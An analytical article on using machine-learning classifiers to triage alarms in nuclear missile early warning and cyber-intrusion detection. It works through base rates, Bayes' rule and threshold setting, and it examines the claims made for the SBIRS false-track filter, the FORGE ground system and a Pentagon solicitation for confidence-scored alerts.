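# Machine-Learning Triage of Alarms in Nuclear Early Warning and Cyber-Intrusion Detection

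## Alarms, labels and the arithmetic of rare attacks

Alarm triage means sorting alarms by how likely they are to be real and how urgent they are, before anyone investigates them in full. Missile-warning centres triage alarms from satellites and radars used to detect nuclear attack. Security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's computer networks, triage alarms about possible intruders. Both receive far more alarms than there are attacks, and engineers increasingly place a machine-learning classifier between the alarm and the person who judges it. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new inputs. The label may be "missile launch", "false track" or "malicious", and usually comes with a confidence score between 0 and 1.

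Can such a score justifiably be higher than a trained analyst's confidence about the same alarm, and what happens in a crisis if it is? The answers depend largely on engineering and psychology, but also on how rare attacks are. When attacks are very rare, strong evidence of an attack can still leave an attack unlikely, whether a person or a program assesses the evidence.

There is more public evidence on cyber-intrusion detection than on missile warning. Researchers have published counts of the alerts in working security operations centres. Governments classify most of what they know about how well missile warning performs, so analysis of it relies on a few official disclosures (some of them decades old), statements by commanders and contractors, and inference.

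### From sensor to decision

An alarm goes through the same steps in both fields. A sensor records something, such as the heat of a rocket motor or a packet of network traffic. Software picks out a detection, which is a piece of the record that matches a known pattern or departs from the usual one. The detection gets a label and a degree of confidence in that label. An analyst reviews the labeled detection, and someone, often more senior, decides what to do.

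*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes the American missile-warning chain following two false alerts that June. Satellites detect the infrared signature of a burning rocket motor, and computers compare it with signatures from earlier Soviet launches. Ground radars then track the missile. The principle that two kinds of sensor using different physics should confirm an attack is called dual phenomenology. The data reach four command posts, including the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. If there is any sign of a threat, or the data are ambiguous, the posts confer. A missile display conference brings in the duty officers and ends when NORAD's commander judges whether a threat to North America exists. If he thinks a threat is possible, a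 threat assessment conference adds senior people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a missile attack conference adds the president.

Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an overview for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes today's early-warning systems as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the incoming data. She also notes that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce the number of false missile tracks. This is a stated aim and not yet evidence about error rates.

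In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied how intrusion alerts are handled at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research facility in Illinois with more than 17,000 active users and a security team of nine. Monitoring software reads the traffic, a rule engine raises an alert when events match a rule, and analysts view the alerts on a dashboard beside system logs and outside intelligence. Since 2020, a router there has also blocked some suspect addresses in real time with no person involved.

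The confidence attached to a label can matter a great deal to the decision at the end of the warning chain. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a US defence publication, ties the president's "launch-under-attack" option to sensor data that indicate "medium or high confidence" of a threat. The probability those words represent depends on every earlier step in the chain.

### Anomalies, attacks and two kinds of error

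An anomaly is a departure from the pattern that people or software expect. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) distinguishes anomaly detection, which treats anything unusual for a user or machine as suspect, from signature detection, which looks for behaviour defined in advance as undesirable. Anomaly detection may catch a new kind of attack, but it also raises alarms about other new behaviour.

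In missile warning, an anomaly is an attack only if the heat source is a missile, the missile is heading somewhere that matters, and the launch is hostile. In the 1983 Soviet alarm, the system mistook sunlight and cloud for missiles. On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four real missiles from the Kuril Islands as troop training. One of them generated an unusual projection of the threatened area, and American officers convened a threat assessment conference. A classifier that labelled all four detections "missile launch" would have been correct, even though none was an attack. Agahi notes that detecting a launch is a different task from deciding whether it is a genuine threat, which requires political and military context.

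In network security, too, a detector can work as its rules require and raise an alert when no intruder has got in. Yang and colleagues distinguish true attacks, in which the attacker compromised the system or caused damage, from attack attempts, in which the attacker tried and failed. They call an alert a benign trigger if it correctly matched a security event that had a business reason. For example, a detector may flag a vulnerable version of Java that the organisation keeps because an old system needs it. At the Illinois centre, benign triggers made up 49% of alerts and failed attempts at least 27%, and in most of these cases the detector had followed its rules correctly.

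So whether an alarm counts as an error depends on the question. If the question is whether an attack is under way, a false positive is a harmless event labelled as an attack, and a false negative is a real attack that the system labels harmless or misses altogether. These terms are safer than "Type I" and "Type II" errors, which are not numbered consistently. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a Stanford publication, calls missed signals Type I errors and false alerts Type II. Textbooks usually do the reverse, because they start from the assumption that nothing is happening.

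Four more quantities are needed:

- The base rate is the share of all examined events that are real attacks, before anyone considers an alarm.
- The detection rate is the share of real attacks that set off an alarm.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that set off an alarm.
- The detection threshold is the score above which the system raises an alarm.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that raise an alarm, but people also use the term for the share of alarms that are false, which causes confusion. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) cite one security operations centre that reported cutting its false-positive rate from 78% to 48%. Those figures only make sense as shares of alarms, because a detector that raised an alarm on 48% of all harmless network events would be unusable.

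### Bayes' rule and the two-thirds detector

Bayes' rule connects these quantities. It is easiest to use in odds, where odds of 1 to 4 mean one chance for and four against, or a probability of 20%:

**odds of an attack after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the alarm is if there is an attack than if there is none. For a simple detector it equals the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate.

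Axelsson introduces the rule with a medical test. The test gives the right result for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. For a patient who tests positive, the likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.01, or 99. The odds of illness before the test were 1 to 9,999. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 1 to 101, so the patient has roughly a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they focus on the test's accuracy and forget how rare the disease is, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy.

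He then applies the argument to a small computer installation with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users, which produces a million audit records a day. He supposes two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, a figure he took from an earlier study of the traces that intrusions leave in system logs. Twenty of the million records therefore belong to intrusions, or 1 in 50,000.

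A detector that never missed an intrusion and raised a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000 would be better than almost anyone could hope to build. Its likelihood ratio would be 100,000. Multiplying that by this installation's odds of 1 to 50,000 gives 2 to 1, so about a third of the detector's alarms would still be false.

The false-positive rate varies across the table. The daily counts of false alarms are based on 100,000 events a day, because Axelsson treats each block of ten records as one event. He calculated the 67%, 58% and 2% figures, and the others come from the same formula.

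| False-positive rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real, if the detector catches every intrusion | Share that are real, if it catches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 95% | 93% |

The results change little across a row of the table but a great deal down a column. A detector that already catches 70% of intrusions can improve its likelihood ratio by a factor of 1.4 at most, by catching all of them. Cutting its false-positive rate tenfold improves the ratio tenfold, and the ratio keeps growing as that rate approaches zero. Axelsson therefore concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms is what limits an intrusion detector. The base rate matters just as much, though a defender has little control over it. If intrusions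 were ten times rarer, a detector whose alarms are genuine two-thirds of the time would see that share fall to 17%.

He acknowledged that his inputs were assumptions, calling the probabilities "subjective at present". He then compared his requirement with the test results published by 2000. Several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, and a few came close to meeting it, though under test conditions that may not have resembled real traffic. Those detectors are long obsolete, so the measurements from Illinois are a better guide to whether the problem went away.

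Yang and colleagues analysed 115,617,526 network alerts from April 2018 to July 2022, which arrived at between 24,000 and 134,000 a day. About 0.01% of them, or one in 10,000, had any connection with a true attack. Because this is a share of alerts that detectors had already raised, it is the starting base rate for a classifier that sorts those alerts. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of the alerts that belong to attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Its likelihood ratio is 90, but at that base rate fewer than one in a hundred of the alerts it flags will be real. The nine members of the team would still receive between 240 and 1,340 false alerts a day.

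The data come from one research centre with an unusually open network, and cover only one of its sources of alerts. A single attack can also raise many alerts. In November 2021 an intruder entered through a misconfigured database and used the captured server to try logging in elsewhere, which raised 1,069 alerts of a single type. Attacks were therefore far rarer than the figure of one alert in 10,000 implies. The centre recorded 11 true attacks in the whole period, and network alerts could not have detected four of them.

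*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a classifier for malicious commands that misuse a computer's own legitimate tools. The model had a low false-positive rate but still produced far more false positives than its developers expected, and they traced the excess to the base rate. They recommended not using such a model to raise alerts directly, or at least filtering known harmless commands out of its results first.

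### What the arithmetic implies for a confidence score

When a detector raises no alarm, there is almost always no attack, but this is mainly because attacks are rare. In Axelsson's installation, a program that never raised an alarm would classify 99.998% of records correctly, so overall accuracy is nearly worthless for evaluating detectors of rare attacks. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision, the share of alarms that are real, together with recall, another name for the detection rate. It also warns that precision is misleading if the test data contain too many attacks.

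A detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate has a precision of 99% on test data in which half of the events are attacks. On a network where 2 records in 100,000 belong to intrusions, the same detector has a precision of 0.2%. A classifier trained on the balanced data may still assign scores near 0.99 to alarms that are real one time in 500. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of correct labels, and without it a score is a poor guide to probability.

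Bayes' rule also implies that a classifier and an analyst will arrive at the same probability of an attack if they start from the same base rate and weigh the same evidence correctly. When the classifier's score is higher than the analyst's estimate, either they started from different base rates, or the classifier used evidence that the analyst lacked or could not extract, or one of them made a mistake. If the analyst's base rate was sound, only better evidence justifies the higher score.

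Extra evidence can change the odds of an attack greatly, because likelihood ratios multiply. If the odds start at 1 to 50,000, a satellite signal with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises them to 1 to 50, and an attack remains improbable. A radar detection with the same ratio then raises them to 20 to 1. This is the case for dual phenomenology, and it is also a case for software that can combine more sensors than a person can watch. But multiplying the ratios is valid only if the two sensors do not share a cause of error. In June 1980 a failed chip at NORAD put false missile counts on displays at two other command posts. Agreement between those displays would have added almost no evidence of an attack, because both drew on the same faulty equipment.

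### Setting the threshold

Most classifiers produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which it triggers an alarm. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but lets more attacks through. Engineers show this trade-off with a receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The curve always runs from the corner where the detector flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. Changing the threshold moves the detector along this curve, but raising the curve requires a better detector or better data.

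Hart and Goldwater describe the same trade-off for missile warning. The satellites have to be sensitive enough to miss no launch without burdening the system with irrelevant detections, a balance the senators called "a continuing problem". From January 1979 to the end of June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine missile display conferences, some only because somebody had repositioned or reconfigured a sensor. They held another 147, about two a week, to evaluate detections that might have been threats to North America. They also held four threat assessment conferences, but up to then had never held a missile attack conference.

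There is a standard rule for placing a threshold, which Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out for classifiers in general. Let p be the probability of an attack given all the evidence. If you act and there is no attack, you pay the cost of a false positive. If you hold back and there is an attack, you pay the cost of a false negative. Correct decisions, for simplicity, cost nothing. The expected cost of acting is then (1 − p) times the cost of a false positive, and the expected cost of holding back is p times the cost of a false negative. Acting is cheaper when

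**p > cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)**

Suppose, using invented numbers, that checking an alert costs $50 of an analyst's time and missing an intrusion costs $500,000. An alert is then worth checking if the chance that it is real is above about one in 10,000, so a high share of false alarms does not by itself prove that the threshold was set badly. The paper on living-off-the-land attacks also favors giving analysts extra false positives to sift over a greater risk of missing something.

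One in 10,000 is also the share of true alerts at the Illinois centre, so on these invented costs the average alert there would be just about worth checking. Checking them all would cost $1.2 million on a quiet day, which nobody would or should pay. The rule treats each alert as the only chance to catch an attack, but a single intrusion may raise a thousand alerts. It also assumes that an analyst is always free to look.

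In practice, analysts run out of time before they have checked every alert. Uetz and colleagues therefore drop the fixed threshold and rank alerts by risk score, so that analysts work down the list for as long as they have time. They assume that every alert takes equally long to check, which they admit may be an oversimplification. Ranking is a sensible way to use limited time, but staffing and the day's volume of alerts then set the effective threshold, so an alert that analysts would normally check can go unread on a busy day.

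The expected-cost rule combines with Bayes' rule to show how strong the evidence must be:

**required likelihood ratio = (cost of a false positive ÷ cost of a false negative) × odds against an attack**

Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out that the best decision depends only on the combined ratio of losses and base rates. Doubling the loss from a missed attack therefore has the same effect as doubling the odds of an attack. A commander could lower the alarm threshold to the same level either because an attack seems more likely or because missing one seems worse.

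### When both errors could be catastrophic

The rule works well enough for the early steps in missile warning. A display conference takes up some officers' time, while missing an attack could be fatal, so the threshold should be very low. Judging by the 3,703 routine conferences, it was. The rule works less well for a decision to launch nuclear weapons, because a false positive could start a nuclear war and a false negative could leave a country unable to retaliate.

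If the two errors are equally bad, the rule recommends acting when the probability of attack is above 50%. If wrongly launching is ten times worse, the threshold is 91%, and if failing to respond is ten times worse, it is 9%. Nobody knows how to measure which of these is right. The harm from these errors also has no obvious upper limit. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, which applies likelihood-ratio tests to the risk of attack, fits statistical distributions to deaths in past wars. It finds that wars on a nuclear scale pose a growing risk even as their probability falls, because deaths increase faster than the probability shrinks. Risk in this sense is an average that depends heavily on the worst cases, about which there are no data.

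The base rate is no more certain. No nuclear missile attack on North America has ever taken place, so its probability can only be a degree of belief, as the Stanford work defines it. The record of false alerts constrains it very little. If the 147 possible threats of 1979 and 1980 had been independent draws from one unchanging pool, the absence of any attack among them would rule out, at the usual 95% level, only a share of attacks above about 2%. The pool also changes, because attacks are more likely in a crisis. According to a RAND analysis, leaders in a conflict or crisis may be readier to launch in response to apparently credible signs of attack. Some of that readiness is therefore good Bayesian reasoning, but nobody can calculate from past frequencies how much of it is justified.

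The likelihood ratio needed to justify acting gives little guidance when these unknowns have even modest ranges. If the odds against an attack are anywhere between a thousand and a million to one, and either error could be up to ten times worse than the other, the required ratio ranges from about 100 to 10 million. A classifier with a ratio of 10,000 would pass or fail depending on the odds and relative harms assumed, which no test of the classifier could settle.

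A country can somewhat reduce its reliance on warnings by changing how it plans to respond. Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, considered four policies for responding to a missile attack, including launch on impact and launch under attack, and argued that the choice among them depends partly on how reliable the warning is. A country that waits for the first detonations has far less need to trust a label, but it must accept the damage and needs forces and commanders that can survive it. Under the rule, survivable forces make a false negative less harmful, which raises the probability of attack at which launching could make sense.

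### Where the two fields part company

Some lessons from network security apply to missile warning, which shares the same arithmetic of rare attacks but has much less published evidence. Four differences limit how far these lessons apply.

The most obvious difference is the volume of events. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of a company-style security operations centre that serves outside clients, reports between one and ten million connections a day, and a single educational institution accounted for over 28 million alerts. Uetz and colleagues collected 15,060 alerts in one week from just six rules of one tool in an enterprise network. Missile warning involves far fewer events. Grim (2025), in the Space Force news release *A Changing of the Guard for Missile Warning Guardians*, quotes a commander's statement that the unit responsible had tracked thousands of missile launches and tens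 of thousands of infrared events in two years. Even 100,000 infrared events in that time would be fewer than 140 a day. The figures come from remarks at a ceremony and carry no definitions, but they suggest that missile launches are not especially rare among the events the satellites detect. A high score for the label "missile launch" may therefore be reasonable. The base rate for "nuclear attack" is far lower, so a classifier's success at identifying launches is not a reason to trust it when it labels an event a nuclear attack.

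The two fields also differ in the feedback they get. A security operations centre eventually learns what many of its alerts were. The centre in *Ruling the Unruly* counts an alert as a true positive if its investigation led to an incident report, which lets researchers compare detection rules. But that centre reports an incident only if at least one step of an attack succeeded, and an attack that no analyst noticed gets no label. Even so, the Illinois centre has forensic reports on 227 true attacks over twenty years. Missile warning gets plenty of feedback about launches but none about a real nuclear attack on North America. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, adds that little data from nuclear crises exist to train a system on, and that peacetime data may differ from what the system would meet in a crisis. Operators can measure the false-positive rate on ordinary days,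 but they have to estimate the detection rate for an actual attack from simulations and from launches that were not attacks.

Network defenders can often wait longer for evidence than missile-warning officers can. Yang and colleagues found that their centre detected 66% of true attacks on the day they happened, and that the investigation afterwards took 53 days on average. Intruders can be much quicker. The one who came in through the database in 2021 was downloading files two minutes after connecting. But a network defender can often let evidence build up. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a middle course between acting on every signal, which is costly, and ignoring signals, which makes the detector useless. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016) analyse the same choice for an intelligence analyst who must either alert a leader to an imminent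 attack or wait to learn more. Waiting allows further likelihood ratios to be collected. In missile warning, an intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes from launch to impact, a submarine-launched one can take less, and officers need part of that time to confer.

Finally, the two fields differ in the consequences of errors. A false positive in a security operations centre usually wastes an analyst's time or blocks an innocent address, which somebody can unblock. A false negative can do serious damage, but the organisation normally survives to investigate it and correct its rules. In missile warning, the consequences of a false positive grow more serious with each step of the response. Before June 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers, had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker force at any indication of a missile attack. During the false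 alert of 3 June, crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. Hart and Goldwater report that new instructions then required the officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews.

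## How missile-warning systems separate launches from false tracks

The main American satellites for detecting missile launches make up the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the Space Force, counts six primary SBIRS satellites in geosynchronous orbit, where each stays above the same region, and several more sensors in highly elliptical orbits. An older constellation, the Defense Support Program (DSP), had detected launches since the 1970s. Albon (2026), in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, reports that the Space Force retired the last two DSP satellites in September 2026.

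The software that turns the satellites' data into warnings is secret, and the Space Force does not publish its thresholds or error rates. The steps below are the standard way to track a hot object from space, and public descriptions of SBIRS fit them.

### From heat to a confirmed track

A burning rocket motor gives off intense infrared light. The Cipher Brief's *Inside the $35 Billion Plan to Track Hypersonic Missiles from Space*, which draws on a report by US government auditors, explains that this makes ordinary missiles easy to spot and then track. Warm ground, fires and sunlit clouds complicate detection because they also send infrared light upwards. Designers can remove some of this background by tuning the sensor to infrared bands that water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb. Little light from the ground reaches the sensor in those bands, but a rocket shows up once it has climbed above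 the densest air. Software removes more of the background by comparing each image with earlier ones and keeping only the points that have brightened by more than a set amount.

Many of the remaining points are electrical noise in the sensor. Software filters them out by linking points in successive images into a track, because a missile moves smoothly while noise appears at random. In an invented example, a sensor with a million pixels takes one image a second, and noise pushes one pixel in 100,000 over the threshold each time. That makes ten false points per image, or 864,000 a day. If the software requires a second point within a patch of 100 pixels in the next image, chance produces only 864 pairs a day. If it then predicts where the third point should fall and searches only 25 pixels, chance produces about one three-point track every five days.

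Random noise is fairly easy to remove, but anything that stays bright from one image to the next is harder. SBIRS sensors also detect explosions, fires and plane crashes, and supply data on thousands of non-missile events a year, according to *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*, a reference page by the Washington think tank CSIS. Albon adds forest fires and volcanic eruptions. A fire stays where it is, but a small error in the satellite's pointing can make it appear to move. Sunlight glinting off cloud tops moves as the angle between the Sun and the satellite changes, and fast aircraft are both hot and moving.

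Software next compares the track with profiles of known missiles, such as how bright the plume is, how long the motor burns and how quickly the object accelerates. CSIS reports that the Air Force's National Air and Space Intelligence Center keeps a catalogue of the infrared and electromagnetic signatures of aircraft, missiles and other military hardware. The comparison is weaker with a single satellite, which measures direction but not distance. To estimate speed and altitude, the software needs either a second satellite's view or an assumption about the type of missile. If it uses an assumption, a good match is partly circular because the estimates already depend on the assumed missile type.

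A crew then assesses the track. *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026), a Space Force profile of an officer in the 2nd Space Warning Squadron, describes tracks filling the screens within seconds of the first alert. In October 2024, the officer led the SBIRS cell that tracked and reported nearly 200 missiles in an Iranian attack. Ayre credits the team with cutting processing times by more than 38%, but does not give the times or the number of false tracks that appeared among the real ones.

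Some automation already helps with reporting, but it does not always outperform the crew. DVIDS's *Spc. 3 Aliyah Sharks strengthens missile warning and tracking mission*, another official profile, credits a junior specialist with beating an automated task "100% of the time", improving the speed and accuracy of missile reports. This anecdote is weak evidence about automation in general because it covers one person and an unnamed task, with no count of trials.

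Finally, ground-based radars detect the missile itself. A radar times the echo of a radio pulse, so it measures distance as well as direction, and it can track a missile after the motor burns out and gives off much less heat. But it can't detect the missile until it rises above the radar's horizon. Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3*, a commentary on US Strategic Command's early-warning instructions, summarises the aim as "timely, accurate, continuous, unambiguous" warning. Waiting for radar data makes a warning less ambiguous but delays it.

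### Northrop Grumman's False Track Reduction software

The best-documented attempt to add machine learning to these steps began in 2022, when a team at Space Systems Command proposed using a classifier to remove false tracks and won $3 million in an internal contest (Sodders, 2023, *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*). The project's total budget was $5.4 million, and Northrop Grumman developed the software. Kane compared the idea to a spam filter in *Three innovative ideas win fast-track funding in SSC’s inaugural Fight Tonight Competition*.

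According to Northrop Grumman's web page *Ground Systems*, the developers drew on the SBIRS archive of real and false tracks. For each new track, the software analyses dozens of features, including motion, speed and altitude, and labels the track real or false as the data arrive. John Stengel, a director at the company, told the trade publication C4ISRNET that the software also uses shape, and that the company would have to add new foreign weapons to its training scenarios as they appeared. The Space Force planned to add the filter without disturbing the existing processing algorithms.

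Stengel said the software would still show operators any track that did not look like a real missile and let them decide. This seems to conflict with the Space Force's stated aim of reducing the number of false events presented to operators. The software may hide obvious false tracks and flag doubtful ones, or it may only move suspect tracks down the list, but neither Stengel nor the Space Force has explained which. The difference matters because operators can overrule a wrong label only if the software shows them the track.

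Sodders reports that Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. A proof-of-concept study used more than 100,000 real and false tracks and found that Northrop Grumman's software could remove 80% of the false ones "without discarding any real-world events". Reim's Aviation Week article, *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, repeats the 1,200 and 80% figures. On its own page, Northrop Grumman calls the software a "concept" and promises a 70% cut, without explaining why this differs from the 80% figure.

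All of these figures come from organisations that proposed, funded or built the software, and they do not fit well with other official counts. If 6,500 events a month include 1,200 false ones for every real one, there are only five or six real events a month, or about 65 a year. But an official quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine some years ago said a typical year had over 300 missile events and over 10,000 "events of interest", or roughly one missile event for every 33 events of interest. The commander's more recent count, published by Buckley Space Force Base, was thousands of launches in two years. At 1,200 false alarms per launch, even 2,000 launches in two years would mean 100,000 false alarms a month.

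The most likely explanation is that officials were counting different things. A barrage of 200 missiles might count as one event or 200, and the number of false tracks depends on whether officials count them before or after an earlier screening stage. But this is a guess, and the 1-to-1,200 ratio is best treated as an illustration of the problem's scale.

### What an 80% cut would achieve

If the ratio is accurate, one track in 1,201 is a real missile. The table shows how the two claimed cuts would change that share if the software never discarded a real track. The last row is the likelihood ratio that all further evidence must supply to make an analyst 99% certain that a track is real. Being 99% certain means odds of 99 to 1, so the evidence must multiply the starting odds of 1 to 1,200 by 99 × 1,200, or 118,800.

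| | Without the filter | After a 70% cut | After an 80% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| False tracks for each real one | 1,200 | 360 | 240 |
| Share of tracks that are real | 1 in 1,201 | 1 in 361 | 1 in 241 |
| Tracks a month, starting from 6,500 | 6,500 | about 1,950 | about 1,300 |
| Likelihood ratio still needed for 99% certainty | 118,800 | 35,640 | 23,760 |

The filter would reduce the crew's load from about 217 tracks a day to 43, or 65 with the smaller cut, giving them more time for each. But passing the filter is only weak evidence that a particular track is a missile. A real missile always passes and a false track passes one time in five, so the likelihood ratio is 5. More than 99% of the tracks that pass are still false.

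The false tracks that pass a filter are also likely to be the hardest to distinguish from missiles. A filter based on speed and altitude, for example, leaves the false tracks whose speed and altitude resemble a missile's. If the crew then judges the remaining tracks by speed and altitude, its assessment will be less informative than it was on unfiltered tracks. Multiplying the filter's likelihood ratio by the crew's ratio for unfiltered tracks would therefore overstate the evidence.

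A bigger gap is that nobody has published how often the software misses launches. The claim that it discarded no real events means little without the number of real events in the test. If the 100,000 tracks had the usual mix, only about 83 were real, and the true miss rate could still be as high as 3.5% (at 95% confidence). If half of the tracks were real, the same result would rule out a miss rate above 0.006%. At 65 real events a year, a 1% miss rate would hide or downgrade a launch about every eighteen months. The value of the test also depends on whether the developers excluded the tracks used to train the software, and on how they labelled the archive, since a launch that the crews missed at the time might be filed there as a false track.

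A crew can correctly identify a real missile and still not know whether the United States is under attack, as the Soviet training launches of 1980 showed. Hostile missiles may also be aimed elsewhere. Ayre counts more than 150 missiles in the April 2024 barrage against Israel, and none was aimed at the United States. To tell whether a launch is an attack on the United States, the crew needs the missile's direction and predicted impact point, which become clearer as the flight goes on.

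### What has entered service

It is unclear whether False Track Reduction ever entered operational use. In November 2023, Sodders reported that it was on schedule for operational acceptance by the second quarter of fiscal year 2025, which ended in March 2025. C4ISRNET also gave early 2025 as the date, and Reim gave 2025. Neither the Space Force nor Northrop Grumman appears to have announced since then that crews are using it.

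The Space Force does announce such milestones for other warning software. SatNews' *SSC's SBIRS Baseline Release control authority transferred to Space Operations Command* (April 2024) reported that the service had accepted a new SBIRS software release for the 2nd Space Warning Squadron. Its silence about the filter is therefore some evidence of a delay or cancellation, but not very strong evidence, because it could have included the filter in a routine update or decided not to discuss a secret system.

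Some automation in early warning is much older than machine learning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop where 30 nuclear and AI specialists, some from government, discussed current practice. According to this summary, the United States combines early-warning data using "classic AI", meaning programs that follow rules written in advance, and is probably still exploring machine learning. Participants also thought that much of the nuclear command system was too old to support modern AI, and knew of no agreed American metrics for judging proposals to add it. In *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) are more inclined to think that integration has begun. They expect warning systems to use AI to combine sensor data, reduce false positives and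 confirm threats faster, but they infer this from Strategic Command's priorities and official hints because the details are classified.

The clearest case of new warning software in use is the Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE), a ground system that processes data from SBIRS and its successors. Space Operations Command, which then ran the Space Force's warning units, announced that the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado accepted FORGE's second delivery on 23 September 2025. This added data-processing software to hardware the squadron had accepted in April 2024. Space Systems Command lists four parts to the program: a common computing framework, the processing applications, satellite command and control, and relay ground stations. It called the delivery a step towards full capability, so FORGE was not yet complete.

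SciTec, the contractor that wrote FORGE's processing software, claims "AI/ML throughout the stack". In its two announcements, the military promises better accuracy and faster detection or processing, but gives no figures and does not mention AI. SciTec (2025) also claims a dramatic increase in sensitivity, which would let crews detect stealthier missiles sooner and track them for longer. This may well be true, but Stengel told C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks. The same should apply to processing that picks out fainter signals, unless the classifiers behind it improve at the same rate. No one has published FORGE's false-track rate.

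SciTec also says it can now deliver enhancements to the operational system continuously. An error rate measured this year may therefore not describe next year's version, and real launches may be too infrequent to measure the error rate of each new version. The system's inputs are also changing. Defense Daily's *Firefly Aerospace Says Space Systems Command Using FORGE for WFOV Satellite* reports that, according to the company, FORGE has since begun using data from a wide-field-of-view satellite launched in 2022.

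### Confidence scores on order

In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the military, sought software that would attach confidence scores to warnings, with responses due by 24 September. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* calls for a tool that combines satellite imagery, radar, live video and classified intelligence reports into a single picture of space and missile threats. The tool should produce "confidence-scored alerts" whether an analyst approves each output, a person supervises, or the workflow is fully automated. It should also attribute events to particular threat actors, a much broader task than distinguishing missiles from fires.

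The DIU set a limit of five seconds, and a goal of two, for the processing delay between data arriving and being displayed, which doesn't include time for people to decide what to do. It also specified how many megabytes a minute the software must handle, but set no minimum accuracy, maximum false-positive rate or standard for calibration. Vendors must give the government enough documentation to evaluate the models and their training data, and show their reasoning and sources. However, the DIU lists a demonstrated ability to validate a model on representative operational cases only as a feature that would set one bid apart from another.

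A solicitation describes what the government wants, and the government may set accuracy requirements later or in secret. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) also presents the project as an aid to missile defence, where operators must allocate scarce interceptors quickly. The solicitation does not mention nuclear warning, but satellites and radars often serve both purposes. Because the solicitation specifies speed in seconds and leaves accuracy open, bidders will probably compete on speed.

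### When two sensors count as two

Dual phenomenology works because infrared sensors and radars tend to make different mistakes. Sunlight on a cloud can fool an infrared sensor but does not return a radar echo from the edge of space, and orbiting debris can fool a radar but has no burning motor for an infrared sensor to detect. If both sensors report a missile on the same path, that rules out most of the innocent explanations for either report.

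How much their agreement is worth depends on how independent their errors are. The chance that both wrongly report a missile is

**chance of a false infrared report × chance of a false radar report, given that the infrared report is already false**

People often leave out the condition in the second term. Suppose that analysis of the infrared data and radar each confirm one false track in 1,000 and every real missile. If their errors are independent, both will confirm the same false track one time in a million, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of a million, well above the 118,800 needed for 99% certainty.

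If 1% of the false infrared reports have a cause that also produces a false radar report, the combined ratio falls from a million to about 91,000, which is too low for a 99% probability of a real missile. If 10% have a shared cause, the ratio falls to about 9,900 and the probability is 89%. If every false infrared report is accompanied by a false radar report, the radar adds no evidence, the ratio falls to 1,000, and the track is more likely false than real even though both sensors report it. Each sensor's own error rate hardly changes in these cases, so testing the sensors separately would not reveal the problem.

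The two sensors still rely on different physics in all of these cases, but they might come to share everything behind the sensors. In August 2026 SciTec, which wrote FORGE's satellite processing, also won a contract worth about $94 million to create a common architecture for upgrading ground-based radars (Firefly Aerospace, *Firefly’s SciTec Awarded $94 Million U.S. Space Force Contract*, 2026). Nothing public suggests that the radar and satellite systems will use the same classifier or even the same code, and a common design can make faults easier to find and fix. But having one company work on both makes shared libraries, test data and habits of thought more likely, and the Space Force should be checking for them.

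Errors can also become linked without any shared code. If developers train a radar classifier on tracks labelled by the satellite system, the classifier may learn that system's mistakes. A satellite report may also prompt a radar to search one patch of sky with a lower detection threshold, which makes the radar more likely to confirm a false report. Such cueing helps catch real missiles, so it is probably better to give the radar's confirmation less weight than to forbid cueing.

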